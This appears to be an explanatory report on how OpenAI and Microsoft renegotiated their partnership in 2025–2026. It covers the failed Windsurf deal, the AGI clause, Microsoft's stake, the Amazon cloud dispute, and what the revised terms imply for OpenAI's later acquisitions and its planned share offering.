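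Google's offer was probably quicker and more certain to close. The buyer of a company this size normally has to notify US antitrust regulators and wait, usually 30 days, before closing. A non-exclusive licence combined with job offers generally avoids that requirement, although regulators can still investigate. Google also did not need to settle anything with Microsoft first.

For founders who had waited two months, that could easily outweigh a lower headline price. It would explain why Windsurf did not give OpenAI more time, but not why OpenAI had failed to finish the purchase in May and June, when Windsurf had promised not to negotiate with anyone else.

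## How OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract in 2025 and 2026

### What else was on the table in June 2025

When the Windsurf purchase stalled, OpenAI and Microsoft had already been renegotiating their whole partnership for months. OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, a change known as a recapitalization. It had promised this to recent investors but needed Microsoft's consent.

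The largest question was how much of the new company Microsoft would own. Microsoft's investment had bought a capped claim on future profits. Siegler put its share at 75 percent until Microsoft recovered its money and roughly 49 percent after that. Such a claim has no obvious equivalent in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was asking for a larger stake than OpenAI would give. OpenAI wanted Microsoft to give up its profit rights for a stake of roughly 33 percent, a person who had spoken to OpenAI executives told The Information, according to Axios.

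The two companies also disagreed about the AGI clause, the contract terms that would change Microsoft's rights once artificial general intelligence was declared. Their 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit in 2026, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Only OpenAI's board could declare that it had built such a system. Microsoft could then keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. It could also lose access to later models if the technology reached a set level of profit. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself.

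In January 2025 Microsoft had confirmed that the contract's cloud and revenue terms would run through 2030. Under those terms, the companies shared revenue, and OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, was available only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI wanted more freedom to sell and run its models elsewhere. It had already turned to Oracle and Google for computing capacity, while Microsoft had begun offering xAI's Grok on Azure.

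Windsurf was a small item on this list, with a reported price about equal to the value of a 1% stake in OpenAI. That could have made it an easy concession, but it also gave the companies little reason to settle it before terms worth tens of billions of dollars.

### What each side could threaten

OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior and asking federal regulators to review the contract, alongside a public campaign. The Journal's sources called this a "nuclear option". The Federal Trade Commission had already examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, so regulators would have taken a complaint from OpenAI seriously.

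Reporting Microsoft would also have been slow and risky. OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature, and Axios pointed out that tighter oversight could end up applying to OpenAI. Siegler read the threat as a way to get Microsoft to negotiate, which seems right, since an investigation could easily have outlasted OpenAI's deadline with its investors.

The Financial Times reported on June 18 that Microsoft was prepared to leave the talks and keep the existing contract, according to Siegler's summary. Microsoft would go on collecting revenue and using OpenAI's technology until 2030, while OpenAI would still have a corporate structure that its investors expected it to replace.

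Microsoft's position was stronger, but keeping the old contract meant keeping the AGI clause. OpenAI's board could have declared AGI before 2030 and cut Microsoft off from new models. Microsoft might have challenged the declaration in court, but it had built Copilot around OpenAI's models and had good reason to want that risk removed.

### The agreement of October 28, 2025

The companies announced a new definitive agreement on October 28, about three and a half months after Windsurf's founders left for Google. Microsoft (2025) filed the announcement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission the next day. The announcement summarizes the contract and omits its definitions, but it is much firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts of the June talks.

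Microsoft accepted the recapitalization and received a stake worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent of OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) calculated the percentage on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts every share that investors and employees hold or could later receive. Without the recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share was 32.5 percent, so new shares from those rounds made up about 17 percent of the enlarged company.

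The 32.5 percent figure is close to the 33 percent that OpenAI had reportedly sought. OpenAI seems to have got most of what it wanted on the stake, although the June report did not specify whether its figure was before or after new funding. Microsoft still did well. A memo to its board in January 2023 had projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire, and the new agreement removed the cap on what it could earn. But the $135 billion is a paper value that depends on what investors will pay for OpenAI's shares.

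Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032, two years longer than before. It also covered models developed after AGI, subject to safety measures that the companies did not specify. This removed most of the risk the AGI clause had posed to Microsoft.

Microsoft's rights to research methods had a separate, shorter term. The companies defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and included models meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft would keep these rights through 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first. The definition excluded model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. According to the announcement, the research rights "will remain", so Microsoft apparently had them already.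 But people at both companies told Semafor in 2024 that Microsoft could not look at experimental research, which seems to conflict with the announcement.

OpenAI's board also lost its sole power over the AGI clause, because an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement does not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them. Until AGI, Microsoft's licence stayed exclusive and OpenAI's API stayed on Azure. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, the contract capped the computing power it could put into the models, but the caps were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

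Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it match other suppliers' offers of computing capacity to OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could also develop products with other companies. API products developed this way had to run on Azure, but other products could run on any cloud. Revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.

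The term closest to the Windsurf dispute excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's IP rights, presumably to protect the devices OpenAI planned to make with the hardware startup io. The announcement contains no similar exclusion for coding tools, which compete with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot.

### The Amazon dispute

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and would become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to use many of Amazon's Trainium chips.

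OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that none of this changed the October terms. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products, and the companies had "always contemplated" collaborations like the one with Amazon, according to OpenAI (2026). The companies also said that Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, including any requests that came through Amazon.

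A stateless API keeps no memory between requests, so a chatbot built on one has to resend the whole conversation with each new question. Frontier gives its agents a shared memory and information about the customer's business, which arguably makes it "stateful". If so, Amazon could host that part. But Frontier also has to call OpenAI's models to work, and Microsoft could argue that customers were then reaching those models through Amazon.

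The joint statement did not settle this. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering a lawsuit because it believed offering Frontier through Amazon would break the letter or the spirit of the contract. Amazon had reportedly told staff not to say that the system "enables access" to ChatGPT and to use phrases such as "powered by" instead. A person at Microsoft told the newspaper "we will sue them if they breach it", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims*. OpenAI reportedly thought the Amazon deal was compatible with its contract.

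Microsoft did not sue. Two months after the joint statement, the companies changed the contract again.

### The amendment of April 27, 2026

The amendment let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, so it no longer mattered whether Frontier was stateless. OpenAI's products would still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

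In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold on Azure, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap that The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. The companies have not published the figure. Microsoft said these payments do not depend on OpenAI's technological progress, so a declaration of AGI would no longer end them.

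Both companies wanted clearer financial terms and more freedom to make deals with others, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI still brought in $10 billion in a single quarter, more than three times the agreed price of Windsurf. Microsoft disclosed the figure in October 2026, and it made up almost 11 percent of the company's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

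Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology when its licence stopped being exclusive. Under an exclusive licence, the owner promises not to license the same technology to anyone else. Once that promise ends, the owner can license the technology to others, but the first licensee can still do everything its licence permits.

Nadella told investors that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's leading models and agent products through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it", according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*.

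Nadella's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 helps explain why Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept its access to OpenAI's technology. He told the court that Microsoft had been "outsourcing" much of its core IP development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so he wanted to be sure it could use the results. Musk's lawyer showed an April 2022 email in which Nadella worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more valuable company.

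Lawyers also asked Nadella about a remark he made in 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman. He had told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability", The American Bazaar reported. If OpenAI did disappear, an exception for acquired companies would leave gaps in what Microsoft could use, while a licence for Amazon would not.

### What would happen to a second Windsurf

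Suppose OpenAI now bought another startup with a popular AI coding editor and some models of its own. The companies did not mention acquired software companies in either announcement. If technology that OpenAI buys still counts as OpenAI's IP, as it reportedly did under the 2023 contract, the published terms would apply roughly as follows.

| What the startup owns | Microsoft's rights, October 2025 terms | Microsoft's rights, April 2026 terms |
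|---|---|---|
| Editor already on sale | Exclusive licence through 2032, with exclusivity ending at AGI | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Coding models already on sale | Exclusive licence through 2032, with exclusivity ending at AGI | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Confidential methods for developing models | Licence through 2030 or until verified AGI, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
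| Records of how programmers respond to suggestions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| A consumer device | Excluded | Not mentioned |

On this reading, Microsoft could use the new editor's code in Copilot, as it could have used Windsurf's. The April amendment would let OpenAI license the editor to Amazon as well, but that would not resolve a founder's objection to Microsoft having it.

Both announcements are short summaries, so the contract could contain an exception for acquisitions that neither company publicized. The Amazon dispute also showed that OpenAI and Microsoft could agree on a public statement and still read their contract differently. But they announced the hardware exclusion, and an exception for acquired software would have been at least as important to OpenAI, so that exception probably does not exist or is narrow.

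OpenAI's bargaining position has improved, though. It has completed the recapitalization, so Microsoft can no longer withhold consent to it while the two argue about an acquisition. Microsoft also now owns 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would indirectly bear about $800 million of a $3 billion price and share in the gains if the editor did well. It might still prefer to protect Copilot, which it owns outright.

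OpenAI could also copy Google by licensing a startup's technology and hiring its staff. A company can usually pass on licensed technology only if the licence allows it, so the startup could forbid OpenAI to share the startup's existing code with Microsoft. But OpenAI would own anything the new employees wrote there, and Microsoft's licence would presumably cover it.

### Later purchases and the unpublished prospectus

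OpenAI's June 2026 agreement to buy Ona could test these terms. The purchase, which is subject to approval, is meant to give OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, a suitable environment for long-running tasks. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex*, describes what Codex would gain from the deal but not what Microsoft would receive. Codex competes with GitHub Copilot, so the deal raises much the same question as Windsurf did about whether Microsoft would get the acquired technology. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have answered it publicly.

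A better answer may come from OpenAI's prospectus. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A company must publish its S-1 before marketing the shares to investors, and normally has to attach its most important contracts. It can black out some commercially sensitive passages, but the definition of OpenAI's IP might well remain visible.

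As of early December 2026, there was no sign that OpenAI had made the filing public. In September, Altman ruled out a share offering that year, citing the work still needed on AI safety (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). OpenAI now expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).
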